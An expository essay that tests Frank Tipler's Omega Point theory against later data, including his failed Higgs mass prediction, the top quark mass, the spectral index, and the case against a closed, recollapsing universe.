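# Frank Tipler's Omega Point predictions: the Higgs boson mass and a closed, collapsing universe

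## The 1994 theory and its six predictions

Frank J. Tipler is an American mathematical physicist at Tulane University in New Orleans, trained in general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. The philosopher John Leslie called him a leading cosmologist in *Anyone for Eternity*, published in the London Review of Books. The public knows him mainly for the Omega Point theory, which holds that the universe will stop expanding and collapse to a single point, with intelligent life surviving until the end. The name comes from the French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. Tipler (1994) set out the theory at full length in *The Physics of Immortality*. He identified the Omega Point with God and argued that computers of the far future will bring back everyone who has ever lived by running exact simulations of them. The theology rests on a chain of physical arguments, which yields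 six predictions about the universe's present and future.

Tipler assumed that life can continue until the end of time, then worked out what the universe would have to be like for that to be true. He called this assumption the Postulate of Eternal Life and recommended it as a working hypothesis, arguing that beautiful postulates tend to be correct and that nothing is uglier than extermination. This is a weak reason to believe the postulate, but it does little harm to the predictions because they are conditional: if life is to last forever, the universe must have certain features. Only later did he claim that the known laws of physics force the conclusion. If the universe lacks one of the features, either life will not last forever or the derivation contains a mistake.

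### What it means for life to last forever

Tipler defined life as information that natural selection preserves. Whatever a living thing consists of, it processes information, so life continues for as long as some kind of machine can go on computing. He then laid down three conditions for life to last forever:

1. Information processing continues along at least one worldline (the path of an object through space and time) right up to the end of time.
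2. The total amount of information processed from now on is infinite, counting only processing whose results can reach that worldline.
3. The amount of information in storage grows without limit as the end approaches.

Tipler counted only results that can reach the worldline because life is a kind of organisation, and a brain whose two halves could no longer exchange signals would not be one brain. He required an infinite total because he replaced clock time with what he called subjective time, measured by the number of thoughts a being has. A universe that lasts a finite time by the clock can still contain infinite subjective time if thinking speeds up fast enough. The storage condition guards against repetition, because a computer with a fixed memory has finitely many possible states and must eventually cycle through the same ones if it runs forever. Tipler did not count such a cycle as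 eternal life.

### Why the universe has to collapse

Cosmologists distinguish three possible large-scale shapes of space. A closed universe has positive curvature and a finite volume, like the surface of a sphere with one more dimension, so a traveller who kept going straight would return to the start. A flat universe follows Euclidean geometry and an open universe has negative curvature; in their simplest forms, both are infinite. If the universe contains only ordinary matter, a closed one eventually stops expanding and recollapses, while flat and open ones expand forever. A cosmological constant, a fixed energy of empty space that tends to accelerate the expansion, can keep even a closed universe expanding.

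Tipler argued that life could not store and communicate unlimited information in an ever-expanding universe, even though computing takes less energy as the universe cools. Storing one bit uses at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The physicist Freeman Dyson had argued in 1979 that life could make a finite store of energy last through an infinite number of thoughts by using it ever more slowly. Tipler accepted the point about energy for a flat universe, but he argued that the living region must grow to hold more information, and that the expansion stretches and weakens any signal that crosses it. Sending an unlimited number of signals across the region would take more energy than life could ever collect. In an open universe, the expansion is faster still, and structures large enough to hold the growing memory cannot form.

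The storage condition fails in both cases, so Tipler's argument against the rival universes is only as good as his reasons for requiring unlimited memory. He used the same condition against the cosmologist Andrei Linde's suggestion that life could survive by moving repeatedly from a dying region of an inflating universe into a newly formed one. Tipler replied with the Bekenstein bound, an upper limit on the information that a region of given size and energy can hold. He argued that this also limits what a region can pass on, and that once life's memory reached the limit, life would begin to repeat itself.

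The remaining case is the closed universe, which collapses in a finite clock time while its temperature climbs without limit, so each bit takes more energy than the last. Tipler found this energy in shear, which is collapse at different rates in different directions. His favoured case is the Taub universe, named after the mathematician Abraham Taub, which shrinks along one direction while the other two stay about the same size, like a ball flattening into a pancake. Radiation heats up most along the shrinking direction, and a heat engine can run on the resulting temperature difference, with the collapse of the universe supplying the energy.

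If t is the clock time remaining before the end, the volume in a Taub collapse shrinks in proportion to t, and the energy density of the shear grows as 1/t². The total shear energy is their product, which grows as 1/t, so the power available grows as 1/t². The temperature rises only as 1/t^(1/3). The number of bits that life can store per second is proportional to power divided by temperature, so it grows as 1/t^(5/3), and the total over time grows as 1/t^(2/3). This total rises about a hundredfold each time the remaining time shrinks by a factor of a thousand. Because it grows without limit, an infinite number of thoughts can fit into a finite stretch of clock time.

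### Why the horizons have to go

The parts of the living world need to stay in contact with one another as well as have enough energy. An event horizon is a boundary beyond which signals can never reach a given observer, and Tipler pointed out that almost all closed universes develop them. In a universe that collapses the same way in every direction, each observer eventually loses contact with every other, however close they are. The region from which an observer can still receive signals shrinks so fast that the energy inside it falls as the end approaches, whereas life would need that energy to rise. An isolated computer could not make up for this by working faster.

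The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose devised the c-boundary (the c is for "causal"), which defines the last moments of the universe by what can influence them. Two worldlines that run to the end of time finish at the same boundary point if exactly the same earlier events could have sent signals to them, and at different points otherwise. If the universe has event horizons, different observers have different pasts and the boundary has many points. If it has none, everyone's past is the whole of history and the boundary is a single point, the Omega Point. Tipler also proved, building on a theorem he credited to Seifert, that a universe ending this way must have finite spatial volume, as long as nothing in it can travel back into its own past. The requirement that there be no horizons is therefore a second reason the theory needs a closed universe.

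A Taub collapse removes horizons only along the direction that is shrinking. Light can circle the universe in that direction once for each shrinkage by a factor of about 70. The American physicist Charles Misner had imagined a universe that collapses along each of its three directions in turn, over and over forever, so that light circles it endlessly in every direction. He proposed this, in reverse, for the beginning of time and gave it up when it proved extremely improbable. Tipler moved the idea to the end of time and proposed that life could steer the collapse with small, well-timed nudges. Einstein's equations for such a collapse are chaotic, meaning that tiny changes grow into large ones, and experiments had shown that such nudges can hold a chaotic system in an otherwise unlikely state.

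But life could steer the collapse only if it had already spread through the whole universe by about the time the contraction began, some 10¹⁸ years from now, because pushing on only part of the universe would itself create horizons. The steering also depends on certain changes of direction in the collapse being chaotic. Tipler acknowledged that this was an open mathematical question, but he predicted that they would be chaotic.

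### The six predictions

From this picture, together with some further assumptions about how life would store its memories in the heat, Tipler drew six predictions:

1. The universe is closed.
2. Its future c-boundary is a single point.
3. The density of particle states (roughly, how many different states particles can occupy at a given energy) grows without limit as the energy rises, but no faster than the cube of the energy.
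4. The top quark has a mass of 185 ± 20 GeV and the Higgs boson a mass of 220 ± 20 GeV. A GeV, or gigaelectronvolt, is slightly more than the mass of a proton.
5. The density parameter, which is the density of the universe divided by the density that would make space exactly flat, exceeds 1 by between 4×10⁻⁶ and 4×10⁻⁴, and the Hubble constant, the present rate of expansion, is at most 45 kilometres per second per megaparsec.
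6. The density variations in the early universe follow the Harrison-Zel'dovich spectrum, and the resulting temperature variations in the cosmic background radiation are smaller than 6×10⁻⁵ of the average.

The particle masses enter the theory through the Higgs field, which fills all of space and gives elementary particles their mass. According to Tipler, the energy of the Higgs field and a large cosmological constant cancel each other almost perfectly today. He proposes that life could upset this balance to slow the universe's collapse while moving its memories out of molecules and into something that survives the heat. This step is much more speculative than the argument that the universe is closed, which doesn't depend on it.

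Tipler called the first three predictions neither strong nor useful, and put a question mark after "Testable" in the heading of the one about the single-point boundary. Nobody can observe the last instant of the universe, but the indirect evidence is against a single-point boundary. Since 1998 astronomers have found that the universe's expansion is speeding up. If a cosmological constant is the cause and never decays, distant galaxies pass permanently out of reach, every observer has an event horizon, and the c-boundary has many points. Tipler had agreed with Linde, in the book's appendix, that a cosmological constant above a very small value would eventually make life impossible.

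The prediction about particle states comes from the problem of memory at extreme temperatures. Tipler supposed that life would record information by putting particles into particular states. Random jostling would erase any record kept in a state whose energy is lower than the typical energy of the surrounding heat, so there must always be new states at higher energies. If there were too many, filling them would drain the shear energy that life needs. No measurement could settle whether the number of states stays within these two limits, because both describe what happens as the energy goes to infinity, and a collider can reach only finite energies. A theory that physicists accepted for other reasons might settle it. In string theory, for instance, the number of states grows exponentially with energy, which would break the upper limit, but string theory is untested.

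That leaves the background radiation, which has been measured precisely. It dates from when the universe was about 1,100 times smaller than now, and slight differences in its temperature across the sky record slight differences in density at that time. Tipler reasoned that the density differences must stay small until life arrives, because otherwise the matter will have collapsed into enormous black holes that life can neither use nor steer. Travelling at nearly the speed of light, our descendants would reach the edge of the presently visible universe when it had grown to four times its present size. Density differences grow in proportion to the size of the universe. Tipler took the universe to have grown by a factor of 1,500 since the radiation set out, somewhat more than the modern figure. To stay below 1 until life arrives, the differences must therefore have started below 1/(4 × 1,500),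 or about 1.7×10⁻⁴. The temperature differences are a third of that, which gives the limit of 6×10⁻⁵.

The measured differences are around 1×10⁻⁵, well within the limit. But NASA's COBE satellite team had announced that figure in April 1992, more than a year before Tipler dated his preface, and he quotes an observed value in the book. His upper limit deserves little credit for being right, because it is several times higher than a value already published. It also doesn't predict the size of the differences, since much smaller ones would have satisfied it too.

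Tipler's claim about the shape of the spectrum was riskier. In the Harrison-Zel'dovich spectrum, variations on every scale are equally strong at the moment when light has had time to cross that scale. Cosmologists describe the shape with a number called the spectral index, which is exactly 1 in this case. COBE had measured it as 1.1 ± 0.5, so the data available to Tipler were consistent with 1 but also with many other values. Later measurements were much more precise. The Planck satellite's final results put the index at 0.965 ± 0.004, and in 2025 the Atacama Cosmology Telescope team combined its data with Planck's and obtained 0.971 ± 0.004. Both results rule out exactly 1 by a wide margin, at least within the standard cosmological model. Tipler had claimed that his theory was at least as powerful here as inflation, the hypothesis that the universe expanded very rapidly in its first instants.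 Simple versions of inflation predict a small departure from 1 of about the size observed, but Tipler's argument doesn't allow any.

The prediction is wrong, but life's chances of surviving the collapse hardly depend on it. Tipler argued that the value had to be exactly 1 because any tilt would make the variations grow without limit on either very large or very small scales. The observed tilt strengthens the variations on large scales, but a closed universe has a largest scale, which limits their growth. In the universe he described, whose far side is roughly a thousand times further away than the edge of what we can see, a tilt of this size would make the variations there only about 13 per cent stronger.

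### Testable theory or pseudoscience

The book opens by calling the Omega Point theory "a testable physical theory" for an all-powerful God who will raise the dead. George Ellis, a cosmologist who has also written on science and religion, reviewed it for *Nature* in 1994 and called it "a masterpiece of pseudoscience". *Colonising the Galaxies*, a philosophical critique by Graham Oppy from around 1999, quotes the review at length. Ellis wrote that the book presented what looked like an undergraduate joke as a serious theory. He also objected that the rising heat of the collapse would break up molecules, then atoms, then nuclei, destroying any means of storing complex information.

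Tipler had seen this difficulty and proposed storing information in waves that would run around the entire universe and shrink with it. This answer is incomplete, and Ellis was right to press him on it. Tipler's calculations show that there would be enough energy for unlimited computing and that signals could cross the universe, but they do not show that a computer could be built out of such waves.

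The word "pseudoscience" fits less well, because Tipler committed himself in print to the mass of an undiscovered particle, with error bars, and so gave his critics an unusually good chance to prove him wrong. The way the book presented its evidence deserved harsher treatment. The newspaper column Science Musings (1994) quoted the publisher's advertisement, which promised "the most dramatic scientific proof of all time", and observed that there was no convincing evidence that the universe would ever recollapse. The astronomer Donald York (1995), in *Something to Offend Everyone*, greatly enjoyed the book but complained that it uses the word "proof" liberally and then concedes in its last chapters that the basic theory is still to be proved. Tipler tells bereaved readers on the first page that modern physics promises they will see their dead again, but concedes on page 305 that he does not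 yet believe in the Omega Point himself and that "the only evidence in its favor at the moment is theoretical beauty".

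## The Higgs boson and top quark masses

Tipler came up with his prediction of the Higgs boson and top quark masses in February 1992, before anyone had found either particle. The top quark is the heaviest known elementary particle, and the Higgs boson is a ripple in the Higgs field. Both belong to the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles and forces, which does not predict their masses. Tipler thought he could predict them from the survival of life. His argument, in the book's Appendix H, starts from the problem of keeping memories in a universe that grows hotter without limit.

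### Why life would have to pause the collapse

Brains and today's computers store information in arrangements of atoms, which become useless at temperatures of 1 to 10 electronvolts (about 10,000 to 100,000 degrees). Tipler's alternative was to store it in waves that travel around the whole universe. He compared this to delay-line storage, in which a computer keeps data as pulses that travel along a path and are fed back in at the end. As the waves shrank, their energy would rise in step with the temperature, so life might never need to move its memories again.

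The transfer is difficult because light has to circle the universe several times in every direction while the temperature stays nearly constant, but in the kind of collapse Tipler favoured, the universe shrinks greatly during each circuit. Something therefore has to hold the universe at about the same size for a while. He calculated that if its size stayed fixed, the temperature differences would be too small to run an efficient heat engine. It would have to contract and rebound repeatedly at around 100 degrees above absolute zero, a temperature at which ordinary computers would still work.

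For a brake, he turned to the energy of empty space. In the Standard Model, the energy density of the Higgs field depends on the field's strength φ:

V(φ) = −¼ m_H² φ² + (m_H² / 8v²) φ⁴

Here m_H is the mass of the Higgs boson and v, equal to 246 GeV, is the strength of the field in empty space today. The energy is lowest when φ equals v, where it is −m_H²v²/8. In magnitude, this is more than 10^50 times the energy density of matter, and we would have noticed its gravity, so Tipler needed a large cosmological constant to cancel it. If life could weaken the Higgs field even slightly, part of that constant would no longer be cancelled and would push outwards against the collapse.

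Tipler proposed that shear would weaken the Higgs field. He added a term to the energy formula, proportional to φ² and to the square of the rate of shear, which raises the energy of a strong Higgs field when the universe is collapsing unevenly. The collapse itself would also help to weaken the field. In an expanding universe, the expansion acts on the Higgs field like friction, so the field settles at its lowest energy, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. In a contracting universe, the friction changes sign and any small movement of the field grows. Tipler estimated, to within an order of magnitude, that the field could rise far enough above its lowest energy for the cosmological constant to outweigh matter, radiation and shear together.

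Physicists already disagreed about whether the shear term exists. Tony Rothman and George Ellis, the cosmologist who later reviewed the book for *Nature*, had argued in 1986 that no such term appears. Tipler relied on calculations by Toshifumi Futamase and by L. F. Chen and Bei-Lok Hu, which include the effect of other fields acting on the Higgs field through gravity. But these calculations were for a simpler kind of universe than the closed one he needed, and for the closed case his appendix cites only a private communication from Hu. Tipler later gave up the coupling.

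The Higgs field gives electrons their mass, so weakening it would make them lighter, and atoms would swell and hold together less tightly. Tipler checked this side effect and showed that all the sizes and energies inside an atomic computer would change in the same proportion. The computer would keep working if it stayed cold and floated in space, but on the surface of a planet it would crumble under its own weight. He had no direct test of the brake because he did not know how to calculate what signs of it an experiment would detect.

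### From "as heavy as possible" to 220 GeV

Tipler got a number for the Higgs boson's mass by arguing that life's chances are best when the universe pulsates as many times as possible, and that this happens when the Higgs is as heavy as possible. A heavier Higgs means a larger cosmological constant to act as the brake, because the energy the constant cancels grows as m_H².

His other reason concerns entropy, the disorder that builds up as energy turns into heat. The Higgs field switched on when the early universe cooled through a temperature of about 100 GeV. If this happened abruptly, as when water freezes, it released a lot of heat, and earlier work by Alan Guth, Marc Sher and others had shown that the resulting entropy would stop a collapsing universe from bouncing at that temperature. Tipler concluded that a less abrupt change, which a heavier Higgs would produce, would allow more pulsations.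 But some physicists hoped to explain why the universe contains more matter than antimatter by supposing that the change was abrupt, and Tipler acknowledged that his theory would be in serious trouble if no other explanation was possible.

This is the weakest step in the derivation. The Postulate of Eternal Life requires that life can survive, which is a much weaker requirement than that it have the best possible chance of surviving. To justify the stronger requirement, Tipler would have had to show that a lighter Higgs gives too few pulsations, but he calculated neither how many pulsations a given mass would produce nor how many life would need. With a Higgs of 125 GeV, the cosmological constant available for braking is about a third of its value at 220 GeV, but still vastly more than the energy density of matter. The entropy argument doesn't require 220 GeV either, since later computer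 simulations showed that the field switches on smoothly with any Higgs heavier than about 75 GeV.

Tipler looked for the heaviest possible Higgs and took the answer from ordinary particle physics. The strength of the Higgs field's interaction with itself, λ, changes with energy. The top quark lowers λ as the energy rises, and a heavy top can make it negative. The field's energy then falls at very large values of the field, φ, so a state of lower energy than our own exists and empty space could decay into it. Vacuum stability is the requirement that this not happen. A heavier Higgs helps keep the vacuum stable because λ starts larger, but if λ starts too large, it grows until the equations are no longer usable.

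A simple case shows how the limit on the top quark arises. If the Higgs is light, so that λ is small, the vacuum is stable at high energies only if

2m_W⁴ + m_Z⁴ > 4m_t⁴

where m_W and m_Z are the masses of the W and Z bosons, which carry the weak nuclear force, and m_t is the mass of the top quark. This puts the top quark below 78 GeV. Experiments had already shown by 1992 that it was heavier than 91 GeV, so the Higgs could not be that light, and physicists had to solve the full equations numerically.

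John Ellis of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had done this in 1990 with Andrei Linde and Marc Sher. On a graph of their results with the top quark mass on one axis and the Higgs mass on the other, the permitted combinations fill a region bounded by two curves. The curves meet at a corner, where the Higgs has its greatest permitted mass, 220 GeV, and the top quark has a mass of 185 GeV. Tipler took his prediction from that corner. The Omega Point theory contributed only the choice of the corner, and both masses came from the 1990 results.

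An older and less exact calculation by Nicola Cabibbo and colleagues had put the corner at the same Higgs mass but at a top mass of 200 GeV. Tipler wrote that he set his error bars equal to the difference between the top masses in the two calculations, partly to allow for corrections that both had left out. That difference is 15 GeV, but he stated 20 GeV, and he applied the same error to the Higgs mass, on which the calculations agreed. His ±20 GeV is therefore a rough allowance for theoretical uncertainty rather than a standard deviation.

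### The top quark

The Tevatron, a collider at Fermilab near Chicago, soon provided the first test. It had begun a new run in May 1992, and Tipler had two possible top quark events to consider. One, from 1988–89, suggested a mass between 120 and 130 GeV. He declared it spurious and wrote that his theory would be in serious trouble if it was real. The other, from October 1992, suggested about 180 GeV.

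In April 1994 the team running CDF, one of the Tevatron's two large detectors, announced evidence for a top quark with a mass of about 174 GeV. The CDF and D0 teams announced its discovery in 1995. *The Higgs boson through the lens of electroweak precision data* (Fischer, Haller and colleagues, 2026) uses a measured mass of 172.52 ± 0.33 GeV and adds a further uncertainty of 0.5 GeV for how the mass is defined. The measured value is 12.5 GeV below Tipler's central value and within his range of 165 to 205 GeV.

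Tipler deserves only a little credit for this. When he sent out his first preprint in August 1992, experiments had ruled out a top quark lighter than 91 GeV, and indirect evidence had ruled out one heavier than about 200 GeV. His range covered about a third of what was left. Other theorists had also arrived at the same value from quite different starting points. Savas Dimopoulos, Lawrence Hall and Stuart Raby got it from a theory that unifies the forces and adds a partner for every known particle. William Bardeen, Christopher Hill and Manfred Lindner got it by supposing that the Higgs boson is a top quark and its antiparticle bound together. Tipler listed both theories and correctly concluded that the top quark's mass could not distinguish them from his own. The way to tell them apart was to look for the Higgs, because the first theory did not restrict its mass and the second predicted a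 different one from his.

His forecast of when the top quark would be discovered was less successful. Tipler expected the Tevatron to need about 200 inverse picobarns (a measure of the amount of collision data). He predicted that physicists would not find the particle in the run due to end in 1994, which would collect about 100, and that they would have to wait for an upgrade to the accelerator. CDF had its first evidence after about 19 inverse picobarns and claimed the discovery after 67, years before the upgrade was finished.

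This mistake had nothing to do with the Omega Point. Baer and Barger (2026), in *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium*, recall that they and a colleague had estimated that 100 inverse picobarns would be enough to find a top quark of up to about 180 GeV. Tipler had relied on a more pessimistic estimate of what the detectors could do. Baer and Barger also write that CDF picked out the signal by spotting the short tracks left by bottom quarks, which top quarks produce when they decay, while D0 did without these tracks and added up the energy of the jets of particles in each collision.

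### The Higgs boson

The Higgs took much longer to find because its discovery required the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN. Tipler expected the discovery by 2000, assuming the machine would open on schedule in 1999, but collisions did not begin until 2009. He was right that a Higgs of 220 GeV would be easy to see. It would often decay into two Z bosons, each of which can decay into a pair of electrons or muons, and those four particles stand out clearly from the debris of other collisions.

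Evidence against Tipler's prediction had begun to emerge before the LHC opened. Even an undiscovered Higgs boson slightly changes the masses and decays of other particles, and by the early 2000s precise measurements of these pointed to a Higgs mass of roughly 100 GeV, with an uncertainty of about 30. The method works well, as Fischer and colleagues show by leaving out the direct measurements of the Higgs mass and calculating it from the other measurements. They get 112 GeV, with an uncertainty of just under 20.

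In July 2011, direct searches by the LHC's two largest experiments, ATLAS and CMS, excluded a Standard Model Higgs boson across mass ranges that reached up to 206 GeV. By December, CMS had excluded everything from 127 to 600 GeV at 95 per cent confidence, including the whole of Tipler's range. On 4 July 2012, both teams announced a new particle at about 125 or 126 GeV, which physicists identified as the Higgs after further measurements. The latest direct measurement, reported in *A measurement of the Higgs boson mass in the diphoton decay channel* (CMS Collaboration, 2026), is 125.13 ± 0.15 GeV.

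Tipler's prediction was 95 GeV too high, 4.7 times his stated error. If that error had been a standard deviation, a miss this large would happen by chance about once in half a million tries. The stated error was only a rough allowance, but he had meant it to cover the known weaknesses of the calculation, so no reasonable enlargement would have reached 125 GeV.

He had made two further predictions about the Higgs, both of which fail along with the mass:

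| | Tipler's prediction | A Higgs of 125 GeV |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 220 ± 20 GeV | 125.13 GeV |
| Width | 2.1 GeV | 0.0041 GeV |
| Ratio of transversely to longitudinally polarised Z pairs | 0.55 | No decay into two real Z bosons |

A particle's width is the spread in its mass, which is greater the faster the particle decays. A Higgs of 220 GeV would decay very quickly into pairs of W or Z bosons. The real Higgs is too light to produce both bosons at their full mass, so it decays more slowly, and the Standard Model width that Fischer and colleagues use is about 500 times smaller than Tipler's figure.

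The ratio concerns the direction in which the Z bosons' spins point. For a Higgs heavy enough to decay into two real Z bosons, it is 2/(m_H²/2m_Z² − 1)², which gives 0.55 at 220 GeV. Each Z boson has a mass of 91.19 GeV, so this decay requires a Higgs of at least 182 GeV. When a Higgs of 125 GeV decays into two Z bosons, at least one of them is virtual, with less than its normal mass, and Tipler's ratio does not apply. Neither prediction was a separate test of his theory, since both follow from the Higgs mass by standard formulas.

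The discovery did confirm that a Higgs field exists, as Tipler's theory required. He had written that if particles got their mass in some other way, the repulsive force would not exist and life would die out. But the Standard Model had required a Higgs field for decades, so the discovery does little to support the Omega Point in particular.

### A better choice from the same diagram

In 1995 Colin Froggatt of Glasgow University and Holger Bech Nielsen of the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen also used vacuum stability to make a prediction, and theirs was much closer than Tipler's. In *Standard Model Criticality Prediction*, they assumed that the Higgs field has two possible states of exactly equal energy: the one we live in and another in which the field is enormously stronger, near the Planck scale, where quantum effects of gravity become important. Our vacuum would then be only just stable.

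Froggatt and Nielsen suggested that something forces two states of the Higgs field to exist together, and that this fixes the particle masses. They compared this to a flask containing ice, water and vapour. Fixing the total energy, the volume and the amount of water can force all three to be present, and the temperature and pressure can then take only one pair of values. Their suggestion would require the constants of nature to depend on an average over all of space and time, including the future, which is a strange idea in its own right.

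Mathematically, λ and its rate of change must both be zero at the Planck scale. These conditions give a top quark mass of 173 ± 5 GeV and a Higgs mass of 135 ± 9 GeV. Fermilab had already measured the top mass as 180 ± 12 GeV, so that result was not much of a prediction. The Higgs mass, however, was predicted seventeen years before the particle's discovery, and the value was only about 10 GeV too high, or 1.1 times the stated error.

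*Is the Standard Model saved asymptotically by conformal symmetry?* (2014) notes that earlier physicists had used stability only to set limits on the Higgs mass, whereas Froggatt and Nielsen got a definite value by requiring the two energies to be equal. Three years before them, Tipler had also turned a limit into a value, but he chose the corner of the diagram where the Higgs is heaviest. Froggatt and Nielsen chose a point on the edge where the Higgs is just heavy enough to keep the vacuum stable, and the real Higgs lies close to that edge.

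The measured Higgs mass does not lie exactly on the stability boundary, though. In *PREdicted the Higgs Mass*, Nielsen (2012) gave an updated prediction of 129.4 ± 2 GeV and thought it agreed well with the 126 ± 1 GeV then observed. *F(750), We Miss You as a Bound State* (2017) put the gap at about three standard deviations. The prediction had moved closer to the measured value, but the uncertainties had shrunk faster. If the Standard Model holds at very high energies, a Higgs of 125 GeV is slightly too light for perfect stability, and our vacuum could in principle decay, though probably not for a very long time. Froggatt and Nielsen's rule may therefore be wrong too, but its prediction missed by far less than Tipler's.

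### How much the failure counts

Seven months before the Higgs discovery was announced, the economist Steven Landsburg (2011) wrote in *This Particular God, at Least, Appears to Be Dead* that he expected a Higgs mass of about 125 GeV to be fatal to the Omega Point theory. Tipler's book had influenced him greatly, and he insisted that Tipler was no crackpot. He thought it was to the theory's credit that it could fail this way: "Science progresses through predictions so precise that we can know when they're wrong." One reader replied that getting within a factor of two was pretty good for something so unlike anything seen before. That might be fair for a rough estimate, but Tipler had given a margin of 20 GeV.

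The failed prediction did not necessarily refute Tipler's central theory, because the predicted mass also depended on much else. A Higgs mass of 125 GeV refutes the claim that the Higgs must be as heavy as the Standard Model allows, but it does not show that the universe will expand forever or that life could not survive a collapse with fewer pulsations.

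## The closed universe, its density and its expansion rate

The Omega Point theory requires a collapsing universe, though it could still be right if Tipler were wrong about the Higgs boson. According to his fifth prediction, such a universe should now have a density very slightly above the critical density, at which space is flat, and a Hubble constant of at most 45 kilometres per second per megaparsec (a megaparsec is about 3.3 million light-years).

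### How Tipler calculated the density

Tipler derived the density from the requirement that light circle the collapsing universe in all three directions before life moves its memories out of ordinary computers. He took from Misner the result that one circuit requires the volume to shrink by a factor of e^(4π), or about 290,000. The average radius shrinks by the cube root of that, about 66, which he rounded to 70. For three circuits, the radius must shrink by a factor of 66³, or about 3×10⁵.

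All this shrinking has to happen after the universe stops expanding and before it heats up to about 100 degrees above absolute zero. If life gives off a lot of waste heat, the universe might already be that hot when it has shrunk back to its present size. Its greatest size must then be about 3×10⁵ times its present size. In a closed universe that contains only matter, the greatest size depends on the density parameter Ω0:

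greatest size / present size = Ω0 / (Ω0 − 1)

This makes Ω0 − 1 about 3.5×10⁻⁶. If life gives off little heat, the universe can shrink well below its present size before it becomes too hot. Tipler's other limit, 3.5×10⁻⁴, corresponds to shrinking to a hundredth of the present size. He rounded the two figures to 4×10⁻⁶ and 4×10⁻⁴.

The upper limit comes from a calculation, but the lower limit is closer to a judgement. Tipler argued that if the universe were even nearer to flat, it would expand for so long that the stars would die and the galaxies would drift out of sight of one another, and life would have great difficulty spreading through it. Within his range, the expansion would continue for roughly 4×10¹⁵ to 4×10¹⁸ years.

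### The Hubble constant and the ages of stars

A matter-dominated universe this close to flat has an age of t = 2/(3H0), so the faster it is expanding now, the younger it is.

| Hubble constant | Age of Tipler's universe | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 14.5 billion years | Tipler's published limit |
| 55 | 11.9 billion years | The weaker limit in his appendix |
| 70 | 9.3 billion years | Close to modern measurements |
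| 95 | 6.9 billion years | The value he thought most cosmologists preferred |

The universe must be older than its stars, and Tipler took the evidence from stars and chemical elements to imply that it was at least 12 billion years old, and more probably at least 15 billion. He therefore wrote in his appendix that the Hubble constant was at most 55 and "probably" at most 45. The numbered prediction gives only the limit of 45, so a measurement of 50 would have contradicted it but still been consistent with the theory.

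Anyone who believed in a nearly flat universe made only of matter needed a low Hubble constant for the same reason, since this calculation has nothing to do with life. Tipler acknowledged in a footnote that a value of 95 "would rule out the Omega Point Theory". In support of a low value, he cited a 1992 measurement of 51 ± 9 by Allan Sandage and colleagues, and he expected the Hubble Space Telescope to test the prediction. An early result from the telescope appeared in 1994, the same year as his book, and was 80 ± 17 according to Marcy's *Evidence of Dark Energy Prior to its Discovery* (2024).

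### What cosmologists believed before 1998

Cosmologists disagreed about whether the universe was closed. The physicist John Wheeler strongly favoured a closed universe, partly because it has no outer boundary, so a theory would not have to specify conditions there. Antoniou and Fay, in *Whence the Desire to Close the Universe?*, trace this and other philosophical arguments through the 1970s and 1980s. They quote a 1974 paper in which Jeremiah Ostriker, James Peebles and Amos Yahil remarked that some people believed in a "just closed" universe for "essentially nonexperimental reasons". The three estimated that the mass in and around galaxies came to only about a fifth of the critical density. Another paper from that year argued for an open universe and discussed where the missing mass could be if someone demanded it "on theological or other grounds".

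In the 1980s, the theory of inflation gave physicists a new reason to expect the universe's density to be very close to critical. Tipler's value was so close to critical that astronomers could not have distinguished it from inflation's prediction. His belief in a high density was therefore respectable, but measurements did not support it.

Marcy recounts that by 1995 several measurements of the Hubble constant averaged 77 ± 11, and most estimates of the matter density were between 0.2 and 0.3 of the critical value. A universe with a Hubble constant of 77, a fifth of the critical density and no cosmological constant would be 10.7 billion years old, yet the oldest stars appeared to be between 12 and 16 billion years old. The conflict was greater for Tipler's universe, which would be only 8.5 billion years old with the same Hubble constant and a critical density of matter.

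Tipler's solution was to predict a much lower Hubble constant. The alternative was a cosmological constant, which allows a universe to be older for the same present rate of expansion. In 1991 Michael Turner proposed a universe with a Hubble constant of about 70, in which a cosmological constant supplied 80 per cent of the critical density. In 1995 he and Lawrence Krauss wrote that unless at least two of the main observations were wrong, "a cosmological constant is required by the data".

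Marcy calculates, with hindsight, that the evidence available by 1995 put the probability that the constant was zero at less than a few per cent. The calculation relies on stellar ages that could all have shared the same error. Few people found the case compelling at the time. When the cosmologist Joshua Frieman began planning a workshop on "missing energy" in 1997, only a few dozen people signed up at first, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026).

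### The supernova discovery

Two rival teams, the Supernova Cosmology Project and the High-Z Supernova Search Team, settled the matter in 1998. Both had set out to measure how quickly gravity was slowing the expansion. They used type Ia supernovae, exploding stars that reach nearly the same peak brightness once astronomers correct for how fast they fade. A supernova's apparent brightness therefore gives its distance, and its redshift, the stretching of its light, shows how much the universe has expanded since the explosion.

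Both teams expected distant supernovae to look brighter, and so be nearer, than they would in a universe expanding at a constant rate. As Scientific American's *The universe is static. No, expanding! Wait, slowing?* recounts, the supernovae were fainter instead, which meant that the expansion was speeding up.

A supernova whose light set out when the universe was two-thirds of its present size is about 20 per cent further away than it would be in Tipler's universe, and looks about 30 per cent fainter. The High-Z team compared 16 distant supernovae with 34 nearby ones and reported that its data ruled out, at seven to eight standard deviations, a universe closed by ordinary matter. The Supernova Cosmology Project, using 42 distant supernovae, also concluded that the expansion is accelerating.

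Two posts to the Extropians, a mailing list for people interested in life extension and future technology, show how the prospects for Tipler's predictions changed. In August 1998, John Clark reposted a scorecard he had written in March 1996. He thought critics were unfair to call Tipler's book pseudoscience, because its predictions could prove it wrong within a few years. He wrote that most people thought the universe was probably open, but that estimates of the Hubble constant had recently fallen from about 85 to about 55, and the top quark had been found in the mass range Tipler predicted. Clark did not update the text for the repost, although the supernova teams had announced their results months earlier.

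By May 2001 Clark had changed his mind. In *Re: Tipler's Conjectures*, Clark (2001) wrote that the universe was open and accelerating, that the Hubble constant was "probably closer to 100", and that CERN might have found a Higgs boson at 115 GeV. He concluded that Tipler was "not doing very well". That verdict was fair, but much of Clark's evidence was wrong. The Hubble constant is well below 100, the signal at 115 GeV was not the Higgs, and acceleration does not show that the universe is open.

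### Shape, density and expansion rate today

In a universe that contains only matter, being closed, having a matter density above the critical density and eventually recollapsing are equivalent conditions. With dark energy they are no longer equivalent, and the evidence bears on each of them differently.

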